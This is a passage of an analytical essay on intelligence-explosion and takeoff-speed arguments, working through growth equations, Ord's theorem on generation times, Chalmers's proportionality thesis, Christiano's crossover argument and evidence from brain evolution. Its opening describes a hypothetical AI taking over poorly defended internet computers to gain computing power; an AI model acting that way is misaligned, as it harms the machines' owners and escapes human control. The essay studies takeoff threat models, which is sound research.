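Yudkowsky agreed. Both programs were far weaker than the people who wrote them, and he expected an AI to stall in the same way until its programmers had improved it enough for its own improvements to lead to others. He added in "Hard Takeoff" that an AI might cross that threshold without any new idea, just as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction by giving each neutron more chances to hit a uranium atom. The AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many, and then have more computing power for every later improvement. His example was an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years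 to make the changes it had already identified.

### How narrow the keyhole is

Yudkowsky counted that AI as stalled, although it was still improving, because he was judging from a human point of view. From that view, progress that takes fifty years hardly matters, and progress that takes a weekend is too fast to follow. The keyhole is the range of speeds between these two, and we can use dA/dt = kAʳ to see how wide it is.

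Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of kAʳ per year, where k is 0.693 so that the initial rate is one doubling a year. Each small gain then takes a time equal to its size divided by kAʳ. Adding up these times gives (A^(1−r) − 1) / (0.693 × (1 − r)) years to reach any level A, or one year per doubling if r is 1.

| Growth exponent r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
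|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.5 years | 107 years | never |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |

None of these curves stalls. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last, but the amount gained each year keeps rising. The curve for r = 1.2 does not look much like an explosion at first, since the first thousandfold gain takes more than five years. By then capability is growing at a rate of one doubling every three months, and the next thousandfold gain takes 16 months.

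A thousandfold gain takes between about 2 and 54 years for any r between 0.6 and 1.7, so a wide range of exponents produces neither a stall nor an explosion over that stretch. For a millionfold gain, the same exponents give anything from 2 to 900 years, and the further we follow the curves, the more they separate into those that take extremely long and those that reach infinity. "Stall or explode" therefore describes where the curves end up fairly well, but it poorly describes the stretch just above human level, which matters most to the people living through it.

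The times in the table also depend on the starting speed. If capability first doubles in a week instead of a year, they all shrink by a factor of 52. A thousandfold gain at r = 0.8 then takes about five months, which is a fast takeoff by the usual definition even though returns are diminishing. So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how long it takes also depends on k.

Yudkowsky would not have accepted this as a refutation. He wrote that he didn't think anybody could get anything like a description of a self-improving AI by solving such equations. In "Hard Takeoff" he explained that real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and sudden windfalls, and that feedback would amplify even small irregularities, so he kept to qualitative predictions. This caveat is reasonable, but it also weakens his own conclusion. He called the keyhole narrow because of how such equations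 behave, and if they don't describe a self-improving AI, we have less reason to think it is narrow. A takeoff with many bottlenecks could also take years.

### Growth that speeds up without reaching infinity

Recent models of AI research often use the same equation and get r from two quantities in the economics of research. One, λ, measures how much additional researchers add to progress when they work at the same time and partly duplicate each other's efforts. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers, and r comes out as 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 if λ is larger than β. (Some authors use the letter r for λ/β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

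In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, pointed out that A in this version measures how much work the AIs get out of their computers. This version describes a growing number of equally able researchers, or a "labour explosion", and leaves out the possibility that they also become more intelligent. He thought the omission made it something of a lower bound.

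Ord's main objection was that the equation has a power of A on the right-hand side, which forces any growth faster than exponential to reach infinity on a definite date. He replaced the power with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). The time A needs to grow from its starting level to infinity is then the sum of all the small gains, each divided by f(A). Ord calls the growth singular if that sum is finite, because the curve then reaches infinity. Otherwise the curve never reaches it, however steep it becomes.

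The function A log A falls between these cases. It rises faster than A, so A eventually outgrows every exponential, but the sum is infinite, so A remains finite at every date. The number of digits in A grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn from one another. But only a narrow range of functions behaves like this, and Ord thought this case would matter little if AI really improved continuously.

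### How long each round takes

AI improves in rounds, because each system must be ready before it can help build the next. Ord showed that this greatly changes the mathematics. Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 2, the next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows very quickly but stays finite, because by any date only a finite number of rounds have happened and each has added a finite amount. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², would have reached infinity halfway through the first round.

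Infinity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Writing Tₙ for the generation time of round n, Ord proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Capability reaches infinity by a definite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never exceeds a fixed limit, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit before a certain date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

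Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time grows slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite. Now suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After a million rounds A has gained only about 14, but it still reaches infinity in roughly a hundred years. Ord concludes that shrinking round times drive this kind of explosion far more than growing gains do.

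Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the clearest example in 1985. Suppose AIs work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on. Each doubling makes the AIs twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, is four years, by which time computers are infinitely fast. Moravec later found that the speed need not double each time. The total time is still finite if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

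Now suppose that no round can take less than six months, perhaps because a chip factory or a training run needs that long. The first three rounds go as before, so computers are eight times as fast after three and a half years, but from then on they double every six months. After four years they are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and after ten years about 65,000 times as fast. The six-month limit turns the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling takes a quarter as long as the first one did.

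The length of the shortest possible round therefore matters a great deal. If the minimum were six months, people would have years to react. If it were one day, computers would become a billion times faster in a month, and the fact that they never became infinitely fast would make no practical difference. Ord's theorem rules out infinite speed in both cases, but it doesn't establish which minimum is more realistic.

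Ord expects the minimum time per round to vary widely between loops. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. He doubts that the fastest loops can improve AI much on their own, because each improves only a small part of the system. He describes a plausible course in four stages. First, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, as long as each round still improves the AI by the same percentage. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some limit.

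*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later reached compatible results with a model in which improvements arrive at random. The randomness does not change the threshold for an explosion, but it replaces the single date with a range of possible dates. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the process except the random outcomes would not get better at predicting the date, relative to the time remaining, as it approached. A forecast that could be off by a year when two years remained could still be off by a day when two days remained. If each improvement takes effect only after a fixed delay, however short, growth can no longer become infinite in finite time.

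*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", similar to Yudkowsky's fission factor, which compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing this number, but only up to a limit. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can't double faster than about every ten months. The number can also fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out. Burtsev's model therefore allows AI progress to explode and then stall, a possibility Yudkowsky leaves out by treating the two as alternatives.

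### What to measure

Applying these results requires a scale for A. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has an r of 1 when measured by A and 0 when measured by its logarithm.

A chess rating is a logarithm of this kind, since each additional hundred points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. In 2008 a commenter, Michael Vassar, observed that human players seem to gain rating points in proportion to the time they spend training, while chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. Yudkowsky replied that he expected humans to get better returns because they look for regularities in the game, while programs search through the raw moves. Humans get better returns in this comparison on either scale, but the programs' returns look poor partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. If we measure strength by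 the odds of winning, the programs' strength grows as a power of the amount of computing rather than as its logarithm.

Ord found that the date on which a curve reaches infinity is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity grows past every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without much happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on a certain kind of task becomes infinite when the system stops making any, though it might still be worse than people at other things.

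Ord also warned that no finite set of measurements can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole curve. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. He therefore suggested that AI companies report their generation times as well as their models' abilities.

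In a July interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. In his paper, he doesn't treat this as a reason to relax. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, we would get a decade of progress every year.

### What might hold an AI back

In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post, Phil Goetz called the keyhole Yudkowsky's most important and controversial claim. He thought it was convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. He also argued that people who keep working on the same problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same rate. If that were true of AI research, an AI whose research effort rose only in proportion to its ability would soon improve very slowly.

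Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of something that would slow an AI's self-improvement, other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He suspected that governments and bureaucracies hold back economic growth, but thought an AI would not have these because they come from human stupidity and conflicting interests. He also asked why an AI would not remove whatever was slowing it down. Goetz answered that societies expand to the limits of the complexity they can manage, and that an AI might do the same, so its problems would always be slightly too hard for it. He was willing to accept that an explosion was probable, but said Yudkowsky should work out equations with specific numbers if he wanted to call it almost inevitable.

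Ord's minimum generation time is a better answer to Yudkowsky's question than Goetz's, because the time a chip spends in the factory, or an experiment takes to run, has little to do with human stupidity. A clever AI could shorten that time or do without some experiments, but it could not skip the wait at will.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in 2010 and identified the premise it most depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds and people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than they are, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent again, and after 49 rounds the AIs are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. Chalmers also considered a case in which each gain is half the previous one, so that 10% is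 followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it began.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he found the thesis plausible. His evidence was that small differences in ability between people can make a huge difference to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers also noted that the thesis needs to hold only for enough rounds to get far beyond human level.

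David Thorstad, another philosopher, objected that Chalmers had argued only briefly for the thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and the evidence suggests that they did not. This is a good reason to doubt that better hardware brings proportionately more intelligence, but Chalmers's thesis is that more intelligence brings proportionately better design. The example of Turing isn't strong evidence either, because he worked with the ideas of many other people, and most people as clever as he was have invented nothing comparable.

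Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long a round takes. Gains of 10% a round compound into exponential growth if the rounds stay the same length, but at one round a year, it would take about half a century to get from human level to a hundred times that. Chalmers thought the last step might take years, but stipulated only that it would happen within decades.

Benthall (2015) tried to show in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that improvement would slow down. He started with an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals optimization power divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a system's optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence and its resistance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. But if the easiest improvements are made first, resistance may also grow in proportion to intelligence,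 cancelling out the growth in optimization power. Intelligence then rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and the growth exponent r falls from 1 to 0.

Benthall then considered prediction, which he saw as an essential part of intelligence, and asked how a system could get better at it just by changing itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until they reached the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently improve its initial assumptions without evidence, which has to come from outside the system. So he expected that an AI would mainly need more data and faster hardware to predict better.

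Benthall admitted that this was not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. His equation shows that rising resistance can prevent one, but whether resistance rises that fast is an empirical question. If it rose only with the square root of intelligence, r would be 0.5 and growth would keep accelerating, though it would be slower than exponential. The limits on prediction are real too, but today's systems could be far below them, and an AI that can run experiments and buy computers doesn't have to improve only by changing itself. Benthall's most useful point is that such an AI would depend on the outside world for data and hardware, so it might have to wait for them.

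### When AI takes over its own improvement

In his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, Christiano made an objection that doesn't require r to be below 1. He argued that when AI takes over its own improvement, it will start at about the pace people had already reached, because if it could improve itself much faster than people could improve it, it would have taken over earlier.

Suppose that human researchers working alone would double the capability of AI every year, and that AI at first adds 1% to their efforts. Its contribution grows as it improves. When it contributes as much as the humans do, progress is twice as fast as with humans alone, so capability doubles every six months. AI could take over at a pace of one doubling a day only if its contribution jumped from much less than the humans' to hundreds of times more, with no time in between.

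This argument concerns only the speed at the crossover, and what happens afterwards depends on r. If r is 1.2, an explosion still follows within a few years, but people will have seen AI research speed up first. If r is 0.8, progress slows down again. Christiano's view is therefore compatible with an eventual explosion, but not with one that starts when AI contributes almost nothing to research.

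His argument depends on AI's contribution rising without large jumps, which Yudkowsky did not expect. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change when an AI understood how to do AI theory, because it could not redesign itself as human researchers would until then. One commenter on the 2021 discussion compared his picture to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, and when somebody fits the part it accelerates to a hundred. It never travels at a steady twenty, because nobody can push it that fast and the working engine keeps accelerating past that speed. Another replied that real steam engines had a long series of worse predecessors. The first ones only pumped water, and engines needed many improvements before one could move its own weight.

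Yudkowsky's defenders can point to the atomic bomb, whose first version was far more destructive than any earlier bomb. Christiano granted that there could be models in which AI goes quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, but said he wanted to see one from Yudkowsky. He also thought something like his crossover had happened before, when human culture overtook genetic evolution while the two were producing improvements at similar speeds, though Yudkowsky disagreed.

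## What the evolution of brains shows about returns

Yudkowsky would not extend past trends to self-improving AI, but he did use the evolution of brains as evidence about returns. Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of this argument in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It has four steps:

- Natural selection applied roughly constant effort to the brains of our ancestors.
- Those brains improved at a steady or rising rate.
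- So the returns to that effort did not diminish, at least up to the human level.
- An engineer with foresight should do no worse at the same problem than blind search.

How much we can conclude depends on the exact shape of the curve. Yudkowsky described it as linear or moderately superlinear, meaning that twice the total selection produced twice the intelligence or somewhat more. He then "folded in" the curve by keeping the problem as hard as before but letting the mind's own intelligence set how fast the work gets done.

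Suppose an AI's intelligence A equals total effort E raised to the power a, and effort accumulates at a rate equal to A. Then dA/dt = aA^(2 − 1/a), so the growth exponent r is 2 − 1/a. If evolution's curve of intelligence against effort was a straight line (a = 1), r is 1 and the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If a is 1.2, r is about 1.17 and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If a is 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes longer than the last. So if an AI must either stall or explode, evidence that returns did not diminish much is not enough to show that it would explode. An explosion requires a curve that bends upwards, and a modest error about how hard selection worked could remove the bend.

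### How much the brain grew

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that humans have a brain three times as large as expected for a primate of our build, and a prefrontal cortex, the area at the front that we use for planning, six times as large.

The first figure is still about right. A chimpanzee weighs roughly as much as a small person and has a brain of just under 400 cubic centimetres, while a human brain has about 1,350. The second figure seems to combine the first with an older estimate that the prefrontal cortex takes up twice the expected share of the brain. Newer measurements don't support that estimate. In 2016 Mariana Gabi and colleagues found that about 8% of the neurons in the cortex are prefrontal in both humans and other primates. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues used brain scans and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter is about 1.2 times as large in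 humans as in chimpanzees. By these measurements, our prefrontal cortex is three or four times the expected size, not six.

The human brain therefore looks even more like a large ape brain, which is how Yudkowsky described it in 2013. He still thought that most of the difference lay in better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so he would have expected humans to appear much sooner if quadrupling an ape's brain were enough to make one. But the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and our ancestors may have had to find better food before larger brains could evolve.

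Part of the fossil record fits a steady or rising rate of growth in brain size fairly well. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres 3.2 million years ago. Early *Homo erectus* had about 700 by 1.8 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* about 1,350 by 300,000 years ago. Brain size therefore grew by roughly 180 cubic centimetres per million years in the first period and roughly 430 in the second. Thomas Püschel and colleagues found in 2024 that brains grew gradually within each species, not in jumps from one species to the next.

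The rest of the record fits less well. The oldest skull that researchers usually place on the human line is about seven million years old and held a brain of about 360 cubic centimetres, so for nearly four million years after that, brains grew by only about 25 cubic centimetres per million years. Human brains have not grown in the past 300,000 years and may have shrunk slightly. *Homo naledi*, a relative of ours, was still living in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain not much bigger than that of *Australopithecus*.

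Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence, so Yudkowsky used it indirectly. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking is of little use, or more neurons add little thinking, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He compared this to cheaper lighting, which can lead people to spend more on light in total because each lamp is better value. He concluded that larger brains and better thinking must both have brought worthwhile benefits, but admitted that this gives almost no idea of how large those benefits were.

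The same reasoning is a problem for his argument when applied to the most recent part of the record, where brains stopped growing. He allowed that the returns might have levelled off recently, though he also pointed out that babies with larger heads are harder to deliver. Levelling off at the human level would weaken his argument, which depends on the curve continuing past that level. But natural selection favours intelligence only to the extent that it leads to more surviving offspring. John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. More intelligence might have stopped producing more offspring while still producing better mathematics.

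### Whether selection stayed constant

The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their survival depended on having good ones, so selection on brains in particular may have become much stronger. If it did, the later improvements took more selection than it seems, and returns may have diminished after all.

Yudkowsky accepted that selection on brains had probably intensified, perhaps by a lot, but replied that if each new brain mutation had helped far less than the ones before, hardly any would have spread and brains would have stopped improving. A mutation that raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 20,000 years. With an advantage a hundred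 times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about two million years.

This limits how far the benefit to offspring can have fallen, but not how far the benefit to thinking can have fallen. If people compete for mates by being cleverer than their rivals, a tiny difference in intelligence can bring a large reward. Yudkowsky conceded this point, and noted that an AI trying to design proteins would get no such reward for being slightly better.

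He also argued that stronger selection can't speed up every change. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, B will not spread until A is common. More selection can spread many separate improvements at once, but the parts of complex machinery still have to evolve in order. He thought this explained why human brains still resemble chimpanzee brains after millions of years of intense selection.

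His other evidence was that no species has caught up with humans in intelligence. If each step towards intelligence were much harder than the last, he would expect the leader to slow down and several rivals to close the gap. Among the millions of poisonous species, for example, none has developed a poison far better than all the others. But Neanderthals were close rivals until about 40,000 years ago. Humans may have helped cause their disappearance, and a species that eliminates its competitors will have no close rivals whether or not returns diminish.

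Yudkowsky concluded that intensified selection could account for the acceleration in brain size and leave "strictly linear returns", which by the calculation above would give an AI exponential growth. On the brain volumes given earlier, selection need only have been about two and a half times as strong after early *Homo erectus* as before to cancel the acceleration completely, and anything stronger would mean diminishing returns. Volume is a crude measure, so this doesn't show that returns diminished. But we can't tell from the record whether the curve bends slightly upwards or slightly downwards, and Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion depends on which it was.

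### A history that had to succeed

Human-level intelligence might also look easier to evolve than it was, because we could only have observed a success. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Any beings with that level of intelligence would still find that it had evolved on their own planet.

Phil Goetz raised this objection in the comments during the 2008 debate. Michael Vassar answered that such luck should by default have sped up our whole history, not just the last part. If so, it would not explain why brains in particular kept improving at a good pace towards the end.

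Shulman and Bostrom showed that the strength of the objection depends on what you should conclude from the fact that you exist, which philosophers have not settled. On the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Easy evolution produces vastly more observers than hard evolution, so the assumption nearly rules out hard evolution before anyone considers the fossil evidence. Many people find that suspicious. The assumption also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you initially gave that idea any chance of being true.

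Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. All of them evolved somewhere, so we can't infer how hard it is for observers to evolve from the mere fact that we did. We then have to look at details that could have turned out differently.

Cleverness evolved more than once outside our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so these cases suggest that evolution can get from simple nerves to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the last step to human intelligence,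 and the shared ancestor may have had some rare feature that made all of these brains possible.

The other useful detail is timing. Suppose people have one hour to pick two locks in order, and the locks take ten hours and a hundred hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, but the few who succeed spend about twenty minutes on each lock on average and have about twenty minutes left over. The harder lock doesn't take them noticeably longer, because anyone who was slow at either one ran out of time.

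If our evolution involved several very unlikely steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the time in which Earth can support life, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of that time. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, which rules out hundreds of such steps because they would have left a much shorter gap. With seven steps, about a fifth of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours did. On this model, then, luck can't have sped up our evolution evenly through a long series of small steps. Shulman and Bostrom also inferred that at most one very unlikely step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

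Yudkowsky went a little further and thought this period too short to contain even one unlikely step. The road from mice to humans, he wrote, is no harder than it looks. But observers always appear shortly after the last unlikely step. If animals had been ready for that step since the first clever octopuses or crows, it could have taken a very long time to happen, as it finally did in our line. Shulman listed this possibility in slides for a talk on the subject.

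Even then, a step that was hard for evolution might be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky's example was the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a few times because half a wheel is useless to an animal. Language is an obvious candidate for a last unlikely step, and AI systems have since learned it from human writing, which our ancestors did not have.

### From blind search to engineering, and past the human level

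The wheel is also Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that engineers should do no worse than evolution. Engineers can picture a whole design, imagine what will go wrong and fix it, while evolution needs every intermediate version to work. He accepted that different parts of the problem might be hard for engineers and for evolution. For example, engineers could take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution did most of its work before *Homo erectus*. But he would be astonished if that happened, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, and he thought anyone who could build those should be able to add the rest.

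Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution's success doesn't by itself justify confidence in engineers, because evolution, though inefficient, worked on an enormous scale. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take at least 10^31 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Engineers would avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for immune systems and digestion, but nobody knew whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

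Engineers have since made a lot of progress without replaying evolution, which supports Yudkowsky on this point. But they produced abilities in a different order from evolution. AI systems could write essays and computer programs years before any robot could find its way through a wood as well as a mouse. Yudkowsky had said that if the two curves turned out very different, he would suspect that engineers had found a way to match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like one. Something similar seems to have happened, which makes evolution's returns between mouse and human a less direct guide to the returns an AI developer gets.

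Evolution provides no data above the human level. Yudkowsky answered that we know of no reason why improvement should suddenly become harder at that level. He also thought psychologists had shown that human minds are badly designed in many ways. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, though their brains contain vastly more machinery than a pocket calculator.

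This is good evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence that they are easy to build. Physics permits spacecraft thousands of times faster than ours, but that doesn't tell us how hard the next doubling in speed will be. Yudkowsky's better point is that it would be a coincidence if returns bent sharply at exactly the human level. However, a gradual bend would involve no such coincidence, and by the formula above it is enough to bring r below 1.

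### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Brains grew gradually as they evolved, but the abilities they gave animals changed suddenly. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few hundred thousand generations ago and have much the same brain parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Many people conclude that an AI might also improve for years without much effect and then suddenly become far more capable. The AI researcher Nate Soares called this a "sharp left turn" in 2022. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, quotes Soares's point that humans could build rockets without first being bred for rocket engineering.

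Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for their technology, science or culture. Their survival depends mostly on other abilities, so there may be simple changes that would make them much better at all three, but that evolution never selected for. Similarly, someone who has bred dogs for their coats for a century shouldn't be surprised if a few generations of selection for herding make the dogs much better herders. Evolution also can't plan ahead, and individuals gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly.

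Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from convincing. The reply assumes that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, which he thought about 50% likely. It also assumes that AI developers keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to their own systems, which he put at 30%. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15%.

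Ngo doubted Christiano's claim about developers more than his claim about chimpanzees. He suspected that we would not have predicted the huge benefits of culture before seeing an example of it. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the networks' limits. Developers may also select for general skills only indirectly, as evolution did. They trained GPT-3 to predict text, for instance, and hoped that more general skills would follow. Its successors get much more training on useful tasks, which supports Christiano's argument, but developers still select mainly for what they can measure.

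Christiano's reply seriously weakens the analogy, because it explains the leap without any sudden change in how hard intelligence is to improve. It also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about returns, because if selection began to favour the relevant abilities only recently, the selection pressure on them was not constant.

### Knowledge that outlives its owner

Another explanation of the gap is that humans became good at learning from each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived well, because a clever person without the local knowledge can't work out in time which plants are poisonous or how to hunt seals. In one set of tests, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration.

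Small improvements in learning can make skills last much longer. If each person copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for about ten transmissions on average. At 95% it lasts for twenty, and at 99% for a hundred. Ngo used modelling by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to make this point. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly, with knowledge accumulating quickly only once skills lasted long enough for people to build on them.

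Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human leap was a one-time gain, which came when people began passing on what they learned. Animals learn throughout their lives, but they lose almost all of it when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Pope supposed that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

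AI developers don't throw away what their networks learn. They spend most of their computing power on training one large network, rather than millions of small ones that they delete after each round, and they train it on what humans have already written. So Pope saw no billionfold waste for an AI to eliminate. He thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs took over AI research or began to collect their own training data, but he expected it to be less abrupt than the human leap.

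His figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a genome. But the argument only requires learning to be much faster than evolution, which it clearly is. The leap was also sudden only by evolution's standards, since humans had brains of modern size for nearly 300,000 years before they began farming.

Yudkowsky considered a similar explanation in 2013. He agreed that the more of the gap we credit to writing and large populations, the less we can credit to better brains. But he doubted that such a young species had already made all the large one-time gains. Humans can't copy their skills directly into each other, as AIs might, so he suggested that perhaps we are only 1% of the way past the threshold. He also raised the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a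 lot. He thought the printing press counted against this, because the press came long after speech and writing and still seemed to have enormous effects.

Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, answered Pope differently. He argued that people have to pick out good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he judged that the public models of early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because they could notice a mistake but did not permanently learn from it. An AI that gained this ability might leap ahead as our ancestors did.

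AI has since produced new mathematics, so it can help extend human knowledge. But mathematics is a favourable case, because software can check each step of a proof. Byrnes was mainly concerned with subjects such as military strategy or running a business, where no program can check whether an idea is right.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, Byrnes used the chimpanzee comparison to argue for a much sharper takeoff. The plan for a human brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concluded that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack. He expects that once researchers find it, they will need at most about thirty person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to an AI that outperforms people at almost everything.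 This might take two years, or almost no time, and the AI might run on a single gaming graphics card. The AI would not have to improve itself, so this would be a fast takeoff without an intelligence explosion.

A short plan may still be hard to find. Evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to apes. Humans also drew on thousands of years of other people's discoveries to invent rockets, so culture may explain some of what Byrnes credits to the brain's design. A commenter on his essay objected that long before anyone can train such an AI on a gaming card, somebody should be able to train a less efficient version on a large cluster and use it to automate much of AI research, which would give the world at least a year's warning.

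In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still used the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as a reason to expect thresholds that nobody foresees. But the book's main argument, that people could not control an AI much smarter than themselves, doesn't depend on how suddenly such an AI arrives.

Henrich also thinks culture changed the brain. Cooking provided enough energy to support large brains, and large brains became more useful as there was more to learn from other people. Larger brains then produced more culture. If he is right, the products of human thought helped reshape human brains through natural selection. This loop took hundreds of thousands of years and nobody directed it, but it is still a closer precedent for self-improvement than Yudkowsky allowed when he treated the brain's design as unchanged by human discoveries.

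### Using the returns without the timeline

Yudkowsky refused to extrapolate evolution's timeline, but his evidence about returns comes largely from a graph of brain size against time. The two are consistent if time is a fair substitute for effort, as it would be if selection pressure had been constant. Once he accepts that selection pressure increased, he has to correct the graph by an amount nobody knows.

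Yudkowsky also has to assume that difficulty depends mostly on the problem, not on who is working on it. That assumption lets him carry a result over from mutation and selection to engineers, and from engineers to an AI. Hanson could object that Yudkowsky would never let an economist carry a growth rate over from humans to AI in the same way.

The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he claims less than the economist does. A forecast that the economy will double every month depends on a specific number still holding after the change from human to machine thinking. Yudkowsky needs only the claim that engineers will do no worse than evolution, which can remain true despite large changes on both sides of the comparison. One can reasonably doubt that evolution's timetable applies to AI and still think that a problem blind search solved can't be hopelessly hard.

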